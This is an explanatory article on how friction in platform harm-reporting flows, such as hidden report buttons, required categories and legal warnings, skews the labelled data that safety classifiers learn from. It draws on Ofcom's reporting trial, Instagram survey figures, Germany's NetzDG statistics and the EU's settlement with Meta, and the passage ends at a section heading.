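# How friction in harm-reporting flows skews the data that AI safety classifiers learn from

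## How does a harm report become something a safety classifier learns from?

A harm report is a user's message telling a service, such as a social network, game, dating app or AI chatbot, that some content, account or AI output is harmful. The user submits it through a reporting flow, the sequence of screens and choices that leads from noticing the harm to submitting the report. PEN America, which defends writers' freedom of expression, uses the same phrase for the steps in which a user shows a platform how something breaks its rules. Friction is anything in the flow that takes effort or time, requires knowledge, or causes the user distress.

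Companies also look for harm automatically. A safety classifier is a model that scores content, or a conversation with an AI system, for harm. The company can then remove a high-scoring item, hide it or send it to a person for review. Developers usually build a classifier from many examples, each with a training label that marks it as harmful or not harmful, or names the type of harm. Training adjusts the model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. According to *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), an overview by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, a classifier needs examples that people have already classified before it can make similar decisions about new content.

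Reviewers look at some items only because a user reported them, so the design of a report button can affect what a classifier learns. The report rate, e(x), is the probability that someone reports a harmful item of kind x. If friction halved every report rate, a company would have half as many reported examples, in the same proportions, but if it deterred reports of threats more than reports of spam, the proportions would change too. The result would be selection bias, the error that arises when the cases in a dataset differ systematically from those left out.

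### One message, step by step

Suppose a woman streams video games, and a stranger comments "nice blue door" on her latest video. Her front door is blue, and she has never shown it on camera. This invented example follows Ofcom's account of how moderation works, which draws on two years of discussions with six companies, including Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Bumble.

The platform's software first compares the comment with a database of known forbidden material. The three new words match nothing, so the comment goes live. The streamer then has to see it, and she may have stopped reading comments months ago. Other viewers do not know what colour her door is, so she may be the only reader who can recognise the harm. She also has to believe it breaks a rule. PEN America and the technology nonprofit Meedan interviewed nearly two dozen writers, journalists, creators, technologists and civil society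 experts. They found that users are often confused about how platforms define particular kinds of abuse, so they struggle to judge whether a given post counts.

Next she has to find the report button. Regulators now treat the number of clicks this takes as a legal matter. In November 2026, Meta agreed to let EU users report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram in two clicks. As Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, this settled a case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms. A service can also show the user an active prompt, a message that asks at a chosen moment whether she wants to report something.

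The user must then choose a category for the harm or rule violation they are reporting. Ofcom found that services typically require this choice. The streamer wants an option like "this person knows where I live", but the choices are harassment, threats and privacy. She may pick one that fits badly or close the window. If she continues, she submits only three words and a category, so the company never receives the one fact that makes the comment a threat. PEN America and Meedan complain that reporting takes many steps and still rarely leaves room to explain why something is abusive.

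Her report joins a queue with the items that classifiers have flagged. Ofcom doubts that moderators could ever clear such a backlog, because there is always a larger pool of slightly less suspicious items behind the ones that look most suspicious. Software therefore sets the order of review. Meta's published criteria include how likely reviewers are to confirm a violation, how fast the item is spreading and how severe the harm would be. A comment that reads like a compliment will rank low on these criteria. It may never reach a person, because Meta uses large language models to take some items out of review queues when it is highly confident that they break no rule, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025).

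If a moderator does open the case, what they see depends on the form the streamer filled in. Lewington (2021) wants reporting tools that make users mark the exact passage they are reporting. *Being 'Targeted' about Content Moderation*, written at the streaming site Twitch with the Fair Play Alliance, a games-industry coalition, gives an example with 1,000 reports. Reviewing them takes 500 hours if each report names only a user and a reviewer spends 30 minutes going through that user's activity, but about 17 hours if each report marks the offending passage and takes one minute to review. The handling times are assumptions, but a gap that large explains why companies ask for precision.

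Asking users to pinpoint the abusive content in a report moves work from a paid reviewer to the target of the abuse. Lewington expects people with a genuine grievance to do that work as long as it leads to action. This expectation rests on an analogy with police reports and petitions for a pedestrian crossing, and the paper does not include a count of users who give up halfway. Lewington acknowledges that a narrow report can leave out context, and recommends sending some surrounding material too. For example, PlayStation 5 lets a user attach up to 40 seconds of voice chat, made up of 20 seconds of the conversation at issue and 10 seconds on either side.

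The moderator reads "nice blue door", finds nothing wrong and closes the case. That decision can now become a training label, "not harmful". The streamer's report also counts as a false report, meaning one where reviewers find the content not to be harmful, whether the user acted in error or in bad faith. Engineers then choose which decisions go into the training set, and they may leave a case out, for example because its harm type has too few examples. If they include hers, it does more damage than if she had not reported the comment, because the next classifier learns from it that comments like this one are fine.

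### From reports to labels

The crudest method is to count reports without having a moderator review them. *TrollSpot* (Li, Gharibshah and colleagues, 2018) tried to identify misbehaving users on Disqus, which runs comment sections for other websites. The researchers collected nearly 7 million comments by about 200,000 users from four news sources between November 2015 and July 2016. Readers had reported 66,400 of the comments, just under 1 percent. The researchers treated a comment as malicious only if it had at least three reports, since a single report can be an accident. They then grouped users by how many malicious comments each had written, and counted the 86 percent with none as benign. Each dataset combined 200 reported users with 200 benign ones who had written similar numbers of comments, because people who comment more also collect more reports.

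The classifier drew on 73 features, such as the hours at which someone posts, the length of their comments and their use of capital letters. It reached an AUC of 0.904, which means it scored a randomly chosen misbehaving user above a randomly chosen benign one about 90% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. But "misbehaving" means that other readers reported the user's comments, so the AUC measures agreement with those readers. A troll whom nobody reported counts as benign, and the classifier's AUC falls if it gives that troll a high score.

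The three-report threshold also magnifies differences in report rate. If 100 people read a comment and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the comment has about a 32 percent chance of collecting three reports. If each reader's chance is 1 percent, that drops to about 8 percent. *TrollSpot* is an old academic system, useful here because every step from report to label is public. It is not evidence that any large platform trains this way today.

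A more careful method uses the report only to decide what a reviewer looks at, and the reviewer assigns the label. Lewington describes the result as a flywheel in which precise reports let moderators label small, distinct pieces of content by acting on them, those labels train machine learning models, and better detection leaves users with less to report. Human review filters out false reports but doesn't add the harms that nobody reported, because, as Ofcom notes, moderators commonly see only what users or classifiers have already flagged. Users and classifiers can also miss the same harms, since a classifier trained on past reports tends to flag what people used to report, and reviewers then label more of it.

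Reports can also shape the list of labels. Ofcom includes insights from enforcement among the things that lead companies to write new policies, and a new policy can give classifiers a new type of harm to predict. When a harm has no category, reports of it are scattered across several others, so people are unlikely to notice how much of it there is.

There is weaker evidence that reports affect thresholds, the scores above which a company acts. A lower threshold catches more harm but also more innocent posts, and a company could in principle use the volume of reports to set it. When Meta raised its thresholds in early 2025, it did not mention report volumes and instead cited its estimate that one or two in every ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes.

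Companies use reports to judge how well their detection works. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* includes a "proactive rate", which is the share of the violating content Meta acted on that it found before people reported it. This rate depends on both the classifier and the reporting flow. If a classifier finds 90 harmful posts and users report another 10, the rate is 90 percent. If a clumsier form cuts the reports to 5, the rate rises to almost 95 percent, even though the classifier is no better. Meta (2026) also described a new AI system as a success because it had reduced user reports of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80 percent. That is decent evidence of fewer fake accounts, provided that the reporting flow stayed the same.

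*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) examines a similar problem with appeals, in which users contest a removal. Because users choose whether to appeal, the number of successful appeals is a poor estimate of how many mistakes a platform makes. It is still a lower bound, since each successful appeal is a mistake that the platform has conceded. Similarly, confirmed reports of content that a classifier missed should show the minimum it missed, but not the total.

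### How far classifiers depend on reports

Measured by removals, reports appear to be a minor source overall, but this varies widely by type of harm. Ofcom cites figures showing that automated flagging first detected 93.7 percent of the videos YouTube removed in the first quarter of 2023. On Xbox in the second half of 2022, proactive systems accounted for all enforcement against account tampering, piracy and phishing, but for only 27.9 percent of enforcement against adult sexual content. Ofcom also singles out harassment as difficult for classifiers because judging it requires context.

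Friction in reporting removes a larger share of the training examples when the classifier is weak. Suppose that users report 10 percent of the items containing some harm, that a classifier independently flags 90 percent of them, and that either event sends an item to review. Reviewers then see 91 percent of the items. If friction halves the report rate, they see 90.5 percent, a drop hardly anyone would notice. But if the classifier flags only 10 percent of the items, the same friction cuts the share that reaches review from 19 percent to 14.5 percent, so the labeled data loses about a quarter of its examples of that harm.

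The share of removals that a company finds automatically doesn't show how much of its training data came from user reports. A company could find 94 percent of its removals automatically with a classifier it trained entirely on reported posts. Neither Meta's report for the first quarter of 2025 nor its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the proportion of training labels that began with a user's report.

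Meta has said that it began testing large language models for enforcement by training them on its Community Standards, the written rules of its platforms. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that the models also learn from past decisions by human reviewers. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), these included decisions in appeals. If that is right, whatever selection determined which cases reached the reviewers carries over into the new models. Neither article gives the number of those cases that started with a harm report.

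Models that work from written rules might depend less on harm reports. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared written instructions with examples of moderation decisions as ways to steer vision-language models, which process images and text together. Both beat the moderation systems that platforms currently deploy, and instructions looked better suited to use at a platform's full scale. A company that moderates by instruction needs fewer labelled examples, so skew in those examples does less harm. However, instructions remove only one of the three possible sources of bias the paper names, the example decisions, and leave the underlying model and the platform's policy. The company also still needs labelled cases to check whether the model applies the rules correctly.

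### Meta's decision to wait for reports

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would rely more on user reports before acting on less severe violations, while continuing to search for illegal content and high-severity violations itself. The effect showed in the figures for the first quarter of 2025, when Meta acted on less content across a range of policy areas and found a smaller percentage of it before a user reported it. The company attributed this partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes. It continued to hide some less severe material, such as bullying, from teenagers without waiting for a report. In March 2026 Meta still described its proactive work as centred on severe harms such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams.

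Sources disagree on whether users met more abuse as a result. Meta measures prevalence, an estimate of how often people see violating content. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent in that first quarter, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found a far larger change. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* that the group found hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* gives some of the group's counts, which cover comments aimed at US politicians. Targeted hate rose from 6,900 comments to more than 30,000, and bullying and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900. Both findings could be right, because abuse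 of a few hundred politicians can multiply without noticeably changing an average over everything people see on Facebook.

It is fairly safe to infer that when a company searches less for milder harassment, a larger share of the new cases that reviewers label for training data will come from users who completed the reporting flow. None of the figures in Meta's integrity reports tests this.

According to The Decoder, language models have taken over roughly half of the review requests that once went to people at Meta, and the company wants that share above 90 percent for some types of content by the end of 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays staff complaints to the *Guardian* about "skeleton teams", some half their former size, and about models that miss nuance, particularly outside English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the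 systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 percent more violations. These claims could both be true, since average performance can improve while performance in particular languages gets worse. As models take over, fewer reports will probably produce a new label from a human reviewer. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asks for more data gathering, openness about the findings and independent oversight during the change.

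Meta's AI support assistant, which the company began rolling out globally in March 2026, can report scams, impersonation accounts and problematic content on a user's behalf. This could spare people some of the reporting screens.

### Labels that do not start with a report

Proactive detection supplies labels whenever reviewers check what a classifier has flagged. For example, Meta reviews every advertisement before publication and holds it for 24 hours during the review, according to its *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2025. It removed 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92 percent of them before anyone reported them. Labels from proactive detection are skewed towards what existing detectors can already recognise.

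Red-team testers deliberately create examples by playing the attacker and recording what they did. Drew, Brautbar and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning*, used red-teaming at the security company CrowdStrike to help build a detector for people who misuse the company's own products. Their labels came from confirmed alerts of an older rule-based system, tickets from staff who hunt for threats, red-team exercises and manual investigations. The paper lists no reports from ordinary users. The four sources yielded so few cases that the team preferred a method that looks for unusual behaviour without labels, and used the labelled cases mainly for tuning and evaluation.

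The new system covered 35 percent more product abuse than the rules had, with 30 percent fewer alerts. But selection bias can arise even without a reporting form. The team measured coverage against known incidents, so any abuse that escaped all four sources is also missing from the test.

Synthetic data are examples that a language model writes for a developer from a description of the harm. They can fill a category that users seldom report, without anyone having to suffer the harm first. Their weakness is that they reflect what whoever wrote the description thought of. A developer who asks for threatening comments will get plenty of explicit threats, but perhaps none that threaten someone indirectly by mentioning the colour of their door.

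The cleanest comparison comes from an audit in which experts label a random sample of items, whether or not anyone reported them. But the results still depend on how reviewers label the sample. Meta bases its prevalence figures on labelled samples, and in late 2025 the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent. Meta attributed this to improvements in its reviewers' training and workflows, which affected how they labelled the samples.

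Random sampling is also an inefficient way to collect examples of rare harms. Bullying accounts for 0.07–0.08 percent of content views on Facebook, so 10,000 randomly chosen views would contain seven or eight examples. To gather 1,000, reviewers would have to label well over a million views, and most of the examples would probably be of the most common kinds. Examples are much more concentrated in user reports, which gives companies a practical reason to keep training classifiers on them even when they know the reports are skewed.

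## How many harms go unreported, and how much does the report button change that?

Most people who come across something harmful online do not report it. Estimates of the share who do range from 1 to 20 percent, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted as harm.

The low estimate comes from Arturo Béjar, who led Facebook's engineering work on user safety until 2015 and was a consultant at Instagram from 2019 to 2021. On 5 October 2021, he emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other executives to say that 51 percent of Instagram users said they had had a bad or harmful experience in the previous seven days. Of those users, 1 percent reported it to Instagram, and Instagram removed the content in 2 percent of those cases. So for every 10,000 people with a bad experience, 100 reported it and two saw the content removed. The email appears in Béjar's *Internal Instagram and Facebook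 Documents* (2023), a collection with notes on how to read the figures.

The high estimate comes from the UK regulator Ofcom. In its *Nudging users to report potentially harmful online content* (2023), six in ten users said they had come across at least one harmful item in the previous four weeks, but only two in ten said they had reported the last one. Some of those who didn't report did not know how, and others felt that reporting makes no difference or was somebody else's responsibility.

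Differences between the surveys may explain part of the gap between the two figures. Ofcom's respondents described the last item they remembered as potentially harmful, and people forget minor annoyances faster than things that upset them enough to report. Some of them may also have claimed reports they never made. Instagram's respondents answered a much broader question.

### What Instagram counted as a bad experience

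The 51 percent comes from the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), a survey that Instagram's researchers ran in the summer of 2021. The slides from Instagram (2024), made public as a court exhibit, list 22 issues. Many are harms that someone might report, such as bullying, hate, unwanted sexual advances and violent images. But the researchers also asked people about seeing too many ads, app crashes, trouble posting a picture, and too few people seeing what they shared.

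By a rough count, eight of the 22 issues concern the app or the company and leave no post or account to report. The survey software picked five issues at random for each respondent, so about 92 percent would have been asked about at least one of these eight. Overall, 51.6 percent of respondents said that at least one of their five issues had happened to them in the past seven days. When the researchers multiplied the share of people who met each issue by how often they met it, excessive advertising ranked first, ahead of seeing other people bullied.

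Asking about just five issues also lowered the figure, because someone whose only bad experience was among the other 17 counted as having had none. So the 51.6 percent certainly understates how many people encountered any of the 22 issues that week, though it probably overstates how many encountered a harm they could have reported.

So 1 percent is not the report rate for serious harm. If half the people behind the 51 percent had met nothing worse than ads and crashes, and none of them made a report, the report rate among the rest would be 2 percent. If nine in ten had met only ads and crashes, it would be 10 percent. The exact rate depends heavily on these assumptions, but the conclusion that most people don't report holds even after a very large correction.

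Béjar's 1 percent also errs in the other direction, because it describes people, while the report rate e(x) describes harmful items. A person who received six abusive messages and reported one would count as someone who reports, although five went unreported. Béjar also does not explain in the email how the 1 percent and the 2 percent were measured, so they deserve less trust than the survey result alongside them.

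In the same email, Béjar told Zuckerberg that 21.8 percent of users aged 13 to 15 had been the target of bullying in the past week. According to the later notes, the denominator was teenagers who had encountered at least one issue, not all teenagers. The figures in Instagram's slides are 14.4 percent for boys of that age and 8.6 percent for girls.

### Harm that breaks no rule

In the email, Béjar asked executives to consider that Instagram's rules might cover only a single-digit percentage of what was hurting people. He did not blame the report button for the gap, and wrote that neither reporting nor more content review was the solution. He described a video about cars that his 16-year-old daughter had posted, on which someone commented, "Get back to the kitchen." The comment upset her a great deal but came nowhere near breaking the rules, so reporting it would have achieved nothing.

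According to an internal Facebook presentation cited in Béjar's notes and based on 2018 data, two in five users had a bad experience in any given week. Those users rated borderline posts, which come close to breaking a rule, just as harmful as posts that did break one.

This limits how much an easier reporting flow can improve the training data. A report of the kitchen comment would have ended in a "not harmful" label, like the report about the blue door, even if the moderator had understood it perfectly. A platform could collect a report of every harm its users encounter and still train its classifier to ignore the harms its policy leaves out. The 2 percent removal figure is consistent with many reports describing such harms, but it would also be low if moderators made many mistakes or never opened most of the reports.

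Surveys of bad experiences also produce far larger numbers than Meta's prevalence figures, which put bullying and harassment at under a tenth of a percent of what people view on Facebook. Béjar pointed out this discrepancy in 2021. It arises partly because Meta's policies don't cover everything that people report as a bad experience, and partly because prevalence is a share of views, not of users. If 0.08 percent of views contain bullying, spread evenly, someone who views 1,000 posts in a week has about a 55 percent chance of seeing at least one example.

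### What people do instead

Instagram also asked people what they had done about the experience. Blocking or muting the account was the most common response, and closing the app came second. Impersonation led to the most action overall, followed by being bullied and seeing someone else bullied.

These are sensible choices for the person concerned. Blocking takes effect at once, requires no category and doesn't depend on a moderator agreeing. But a block alone doesn't send the message to a reviewer, so it produces no training label unless the company has built another way to use it. It also leaves the sender free to do the same to someone else. According to Béjar, the same daughter had received unsolicited sexual pictures from boys since she was 14, and she responded by blocking them. She asked why boys would stop if they were only blocked.

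Users who don't report a harm have often noticed it, judged it to be bad and responded in some other way. A different screen at the right moment could therefore plausibly lead some of them to report it.

### Ofcom's trial of the report button

The best test of this is a randomised trial that the research firm Kantar Public ran for Ofcom in January 2022. In *Ofcom online trials*, Ratajczak, Yang and colleagues (2022) recruited 2,400 UK adults aged 18 to 69 who had used a video-sharing platform in the past year. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of a mock platform they had built, aiming for 600 per version.

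Every participant saw six videos in random order. Three were neutral: a recipe for vegan matcha pancakes, a rocket booster landing and a piece on celebrity break-ups. The other three were legal but potentially harmful: misinformation about Covid-19 vaccines, a fight on the London Underground that began with racial harassment, and a homophobic clip. Participants could like, dislike, comment, share, skip or report.

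The control version copied the layout of most real platforms, with the report option hidden behind an ellipsis below the video. The next version replaced this with a visible flag beside the "like" and "share" buttons, which led straight to the list of reasons when clicked. A third version kept the flag and added a prompt offering the option to report a video when someone disliked it or commented on it. The last version kept both features, shortened the list of harm types and simplified its headings.

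After the six videos, the researchers showed everyone a seventh, of children fighting, and this time asked them to report it. This tested whether people could choose a suitable category when asked to report.

| Version of the platform | Reported at least one harmful video | Reports of neutral videos | Reported the extra video in a correct category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report option behind an ellipsis | 2% | 2 | 12% |
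| Visible flag | 6% | 2 | 19% |
| Flag and active prompt | 22% | 2 | 22% |
| Flag, prompt and simpler categories | 21% | 12 | 48% |

Moving the button tripled the share of participants who reported anything, and adding a prompt had a much larger effect. In all three redesigned versions, more participants reported than in the control, by margins that would very rarely occur by chance. Both versions with a prompt also drew more reporters than the version that only moved the button. Simplifying the categories did not further increase the number of people reporting, though the researchers had predicted it would.

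Even the best versions left most of the harm unreported. Ratajczak and colleagues give the share of participants who reported one, two or all three of the harmful videos, which is enough to calculate a rate per showing. People reported a harmful video about 12 percent of the times they were shown one with the prompt, and between 1 and 2 percent of the times in the control version. These rates are closer to e(x) than the headline figures are, because they count reported items, which are what a reviewer receives, rather than people willing to report.

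### Accuracy and false reports

The simpler categories did help people choose correctly. In the control version, only about one participant in eight filed a report in an acceptable category, even though the researchers had just asked for one, compared with almost half when the categories were simpler. The percentages in the table's last column follow from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model, with anyone who skipped the extra video counted as a failure.

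The result is less clear for videos that people reported of their own accord. Both versions with a prompt produced more correctly categorised reports than the control, but the long and short lists did not differ significantly. Few people had reported anything, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Doubling the number of people who choose the right category may help training data as much as a rise in reports, since the user's choice can decide which team gets a case or which label it receives.

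Participants rarely reported neutral videos, doing so twice in each of the first three versions and 12 times in the last, out of about 1,800 showings of neutral videos per version. The researchers warned against drawing any conclusion from the 12 because the numbers were too small to compare. That is reasonable, since one careless participant could account for three of the 12. Still, the increase occurred in the version that made reporting easiest, so anyone repeating the trial should check whether it recurs.

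Ofcom concluded that the prompt had not increased reporting at the expense of accuracy. The trial supports this for videos about pancakes and rockets, which hardly anyone has a motive to report. It did not include a video that some viewers would dislike for reasons unrelated to harm, such as one expressing a lawful but unpopular political opinion. A prompt that appears after a dislike could produce many more false reports on such a video, because it would reach the viewers who are annoyed by it.

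### Where the mock platform lost people

Participants finished every report they started on a harmful video in the first three versions and left five unfinished in the last. Nearly everyone who opened the form completed it, so almost all the missing reports were never started.

Not knowing about the report option cannot explain much of that loss. Before the videos began, each participant saw a labelled picture of the interface and practised on a harmless clip, so people in the control group had just learned where the option was. Yet 98 percent of them never used it, while up to 27 percent clicked "dislike" on the potentially harmful videos. They seem to have chosen the visible dislike button over a report option they knew about but could not see. Ofcom later tested short tutorials as well, but this result suggests that not knowing about the button is only part of the problem.

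Participants' stated willingness to report was a poor guide to their behavior. At the end, the researchers asked whether they would report potentially harmful videos in the future. The median answer was 6 ("agree") on a scale from 1 to 7, yet most participants had just watched three such videos without reporting any. This is a good reason to treat survey answers about reporting, including Ofcom's two in ten, as closer to an upper limit than to a measurement.

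The results could be higher or lower on a real platform than on the mock one. The consent screen warned participants that they might see violence, extreme views or harmful content, which may have primed them to look for it. Ofcom adds that people in an experiment tend to do what they think is socially desirable, which here means reporting. Each person also used the platform only once, and someone who saw the prompt several times a day might learn to dismiss it without reading it.

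Nobody in the trial had anything to gain by reporting. The videos did not target the participants, the people in them could not contact the participants again, and no moderator was going to remove anything. A woman receiving threats has a stronger motive to report than a panel member earning points for watching six clips. The researchers left out self-harm and suicide for ethical reasons, so the trial doesn't show how people respond to the most distressing content.

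The forms in the simulation were also far easier than many real ones, since they did not require a legal argument or an email address. Nobody abandoned them, but that is no evidence that people finish longer, real forms.

### Which harms gain from an easier button

Whether a visible flag reduces selection bias depends on how it affects reporting of each kind of harm. The trial's published results compare versions of the interface but not types of harm. The control group filed so few reports that a comparison between racism and vaccine misinformation would have been unlikely to detect a difference.

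Audience size causes some skew even if every user behaves the same way. Suppose each person who sees a harmful item has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of everyone else. A public comment with 100 readers then has a 63 percent chance of at least one report, while a private message to one person has a 1 percent chance. If a better button raises each person's chance to 3 percent, the comment's chance rises to 95 percent and the message's to 3 percent. This reduces the skew, but the comment is still about 32 times as likely as the message to be reported, down from 63 times.

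Many harms happen in private. In the Instagram survey, people who had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week said this happened in direct messages 68.6 percent of the time, and the figure for contact from fake accounts was 73.1 percent. By contrast, people who had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to do so saw it across many parts of the app, where other users could also have reported it.

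Assuming that readers report independently somewhat overstates how likely public content is to be reported. Each reader of a nasty comment may suppose that someone else has already reported it, which is one of the reasons people gave Ofcom for not reporting. But only the recipient can report a private message, and if she closes the app without doing so, the harm doesn't appear in the reports at all.

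An active prompt also adds its own selection bias. In the trial it appeared only after a dislike or a comment, so it could not reach people who reacted by leaving. Dislikes ranged from 23 percent for the vaccine video to 27 percent for the homophobic one. That difference is small, but it illustrates how content that provokes an open reaction would get more prompts, therefore more reports, and eventually more labels, while harm that makes people go quiet would gain least.

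### Complaints under the German law of 2018

Evidence from real platforms is messier. The most striking numbers were published under Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which took full effect in January 2018. The law required large social networks to remove "manifestly unlawful" content within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish figures every six months.

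*Reading between the lines and the numbers* (Heldt, 2019) compared the first reports. From January to June 2018, Twitter counted 264,818 complaints under the law and YouTube counted 214,827. Facebook, which had the most users of the three, counted 886. In the second half of the year, Twitter counted 256,462, YouTube 250,957 and Facebook 500.

Twitter and YouTube let users who flagged a post tick an extra box to say that it broke German law. Facebook left this option out of the reporting tool beside each post, so users had to find a separate link next to the site's "Impressum", the page of company details that German websites must carry. Heldt noted that this link is hard to find for someone who wants to report hate speech, though the location is easy to find for someone looking for Facebook's address.

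Anyone who found the form then read a warning that false statements could be punishable by law. Heldt points out that this rule does not apply to statements made to a private company. The warning may have deterred some people who had no genuine complaint, but it could also have deterred users who were right about the harm but unsure about the law.

A warning of this kind probably skews reports more than an extra click does. A click takes roughly the same effort whatever the harm, but a threat of legal consequences most deters people who can't be certain they are right, and that certainty depends on the subject. Someone reporting a swastika in Germany has less to fear from the warning than someone reporting an insult that might not amount to criminal defamation. No one has measured this effect in the NetzDG figures, but we would expect it if users took the warning at face value.

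The gap between 886 and 264,818 mainly reflects which form people used, and doesn't show that Facebook's design suppressed hundreds of thousands of reports. Facebook's ordinary reporting tool still offered categories such as hate speech, violence and harassment, and reports made there did not count as complaints under the NetzDG. A German user could therefore report an unlawful post in a few clicks without appearing in the statistics. The published figures don't show how many people gave up altogether. Heldt thought the link between the form's location and the number of complaints seemed obvious but needed careful analysis.

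The choice of form still affected what reviewers saw. All three companies checked complaints against their own community rules first, and applied German law only if the post passed that check and the user had complained under the NetzDG. A post that Facebook's rules allowed but German criminal law did not could therefore never be reviewed under German law if the user had picked the more convenient form. A classifier most needs an expert's label on cases near the edge of the law, and Facebook's dedicated team received very few of them. The team had about 65 people in August 2018 and had received fewer than 14 complaints per person in the preceding half-year, compared with more than 2,000 per person for YouTube's team of about 100.

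### Facebook's added friction in 2019

The German comparison involves three companies with different users and rules. Watching one platform change its own reporting flow would be more informative, and something close to that happened in 2019. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2021, based on internal documents, that Facebook had made content harder to report as part of an effort to cut the cost of reviewing hate speech. Complaints fell, which also made the company's automated detection look more successful than it was.

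Facebook wanted fewer complaints, added friction to reporting, and got fewer. This is useful evidence that friction reduces reporting, but weak evidence of how much, because Facebook also changed how it handled complaints during the same period. The drop in the total also doesn't show which complaints disappeared. If most of them were false reports, the reviewers would have lost little and the labels might even have improved. But if people reporting subtle or frightening abuse gave up first, the drop removed the examples that are hardest to get for a classifier in any other way. To distinguish these possibilities, Facebook would have needed to label a random sample of posts before and after the change.

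### The EU's case against Meta

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give people an easy way to report illegal content. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024. In October 2025, the Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* that neither Facebook nor Instagram provided a simple mechanism for reporting such content. According to Stanciuc, Meta disagreed that it had broken the rules but continued negotiating.

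In April 2026 the European Commission (2026) found, again provisionally, that users reporting a child under 13 on Meta's platforms needed up to seven clicks to reach the form, and that the form did not fill in the information Meta already held about the user.

The two-click settlement followed on 30 November 2026, when the Commission made Meta's promises legally binding. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* gives the company four months to carry them out, so the changes are due by the end of March 2027. They go well beyond the number of clicks. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), Meta must:

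- make the reporting tool accessible within two clicks, where users previously needed 11 to 20
- fill in the user's name and the address of the post for anyone who is signed in
- let users choose from common categories such as fraud, scams and illegal goods, instead of writing a legal explanation
- separate reports of illegal content from reports that a post breaks Meta's own terms
- remove "emotionally manipulative language", including prompts that urge users to consult a lawyer before they report

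The promised two clicks only take the user to the reporting tool, where they still have to complete any required steps. If the earlier count of 11 to 20 clicks included filling in the form, the improvement is smaller than it appears.

The other changes may matter more. Requiring users to explain why a post is illegal favours those who know some law, and many struggle even to match what happened to them with a legal category. The advice to see a lawyer, like the warning on Facebook's German form in 2018, adds hardly any clicks but gives ordinary people a reason to think reporting is risky.

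Having users choose from a list could change the mix of reports as well as their number. Fraud, scams and illegal goods will become much easier to report because they have their own categories. Harms with no obvious category will gain less, even if the list is just as quick to reach. Meta's classifiers could then receive many new examples of scams but few of other harms, which would make the skew worse even as total reports rise.

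Ofcom's trial is a poor basis for predicting how many more reports Meta will get. It tested a hidden button against a visible one, on a platform where nearly everyone who opened the form finished it. The old EU flow seems to have lost people partway through, by wearing them down. Removing nine or more clicks might have a larger effect than making the button visible, or a smaller one if the people willing to click 20 times were the only ones who cared enough to report.

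The change should at least be easier to study than the German law was. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson describing the Digital Services Act's aim as "a change in design and behaviour". Meta will change the design for EU users on a known timetable, and if it keeps the current design elsewhere, researchers could compare reports from EU and non-EU users before and after the change.

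Measuring the effect of a more prominent form for reporting illegal content would require figures for both that form and Meta's ordinary reporting tool. In 2018, the form was hard to find, which made it look as though German Facebook users had almost nothing unlawful to report, when many were probably using the ordinary tool. In 2027, a prominent form could make it look as though users had much more unlawful content to report, if they start using it for posts they would previously have reported under Meta's own rules.

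## What do required categories do to the labels?

Requiring users to choose a category for the harm or rule violation they are reporting can damage training labels in two ways. Some users give up at this step, so the company never receives their reports. Others choose a category that doesn't match what happened, so the company's records contain mislabeled reports.

Users who give up on a report lower the report rate, e(x), but users who pick the wrong category don't, so a company that only counts reports won't notice their mistakes. Let m(x) be the probability that someone who reports a harm of kind x picks the matching category. The company then receives correctly labeled reports for a share e(x) × m(x) of those harms. Suppose that scams and intimate images posted without consent are equally common, and that users report 10 percent of each. If they pick the right category for 90 percent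 of the scams they report but only 15 percent of the images, the company gets six correctly labeled scam reports for every correctly labeled image report, even though users report both equally often.

Users choose the wrong category for at least four reasons: no category fits, several fit, the category names use legal or unfamiliar terms, or they have learned that a different category gets a response.

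### How many people give up

Nearly everyone who opened the form in Ofcom's trial finished it, but that form was short. *Between Click and Consequence* (2025), by the German civil society organisation Das NETTZ, tested more realistic forms. It surveyed 2,040 regular platform users and randomly assigned them to simulations of the reporting flows of Meta, TikTok or X. Participants could report a post under the platform's own rules or as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. They abandoned 4 percent of the reports under platform rules and 27 percent of the reports of illegal content. Of the 117 people who quit, about a quarter said the options overwhelmed them, and 32 percent said they no longer knew how to continue.

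The category step may not be the only reason 27 percent quit the legal route, because legal reports can also require personal data and an explanation. Participants also chose the route themselves, and only 9 percent did so in Meta's version, 2 percent in TikTok's and 11 percent in X's. If the three groups were the same size, about 150 people took the legal route and about 40 of them quit. About 75 would then have quit the ordinary route, because so many more people used it.

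### When no category fits

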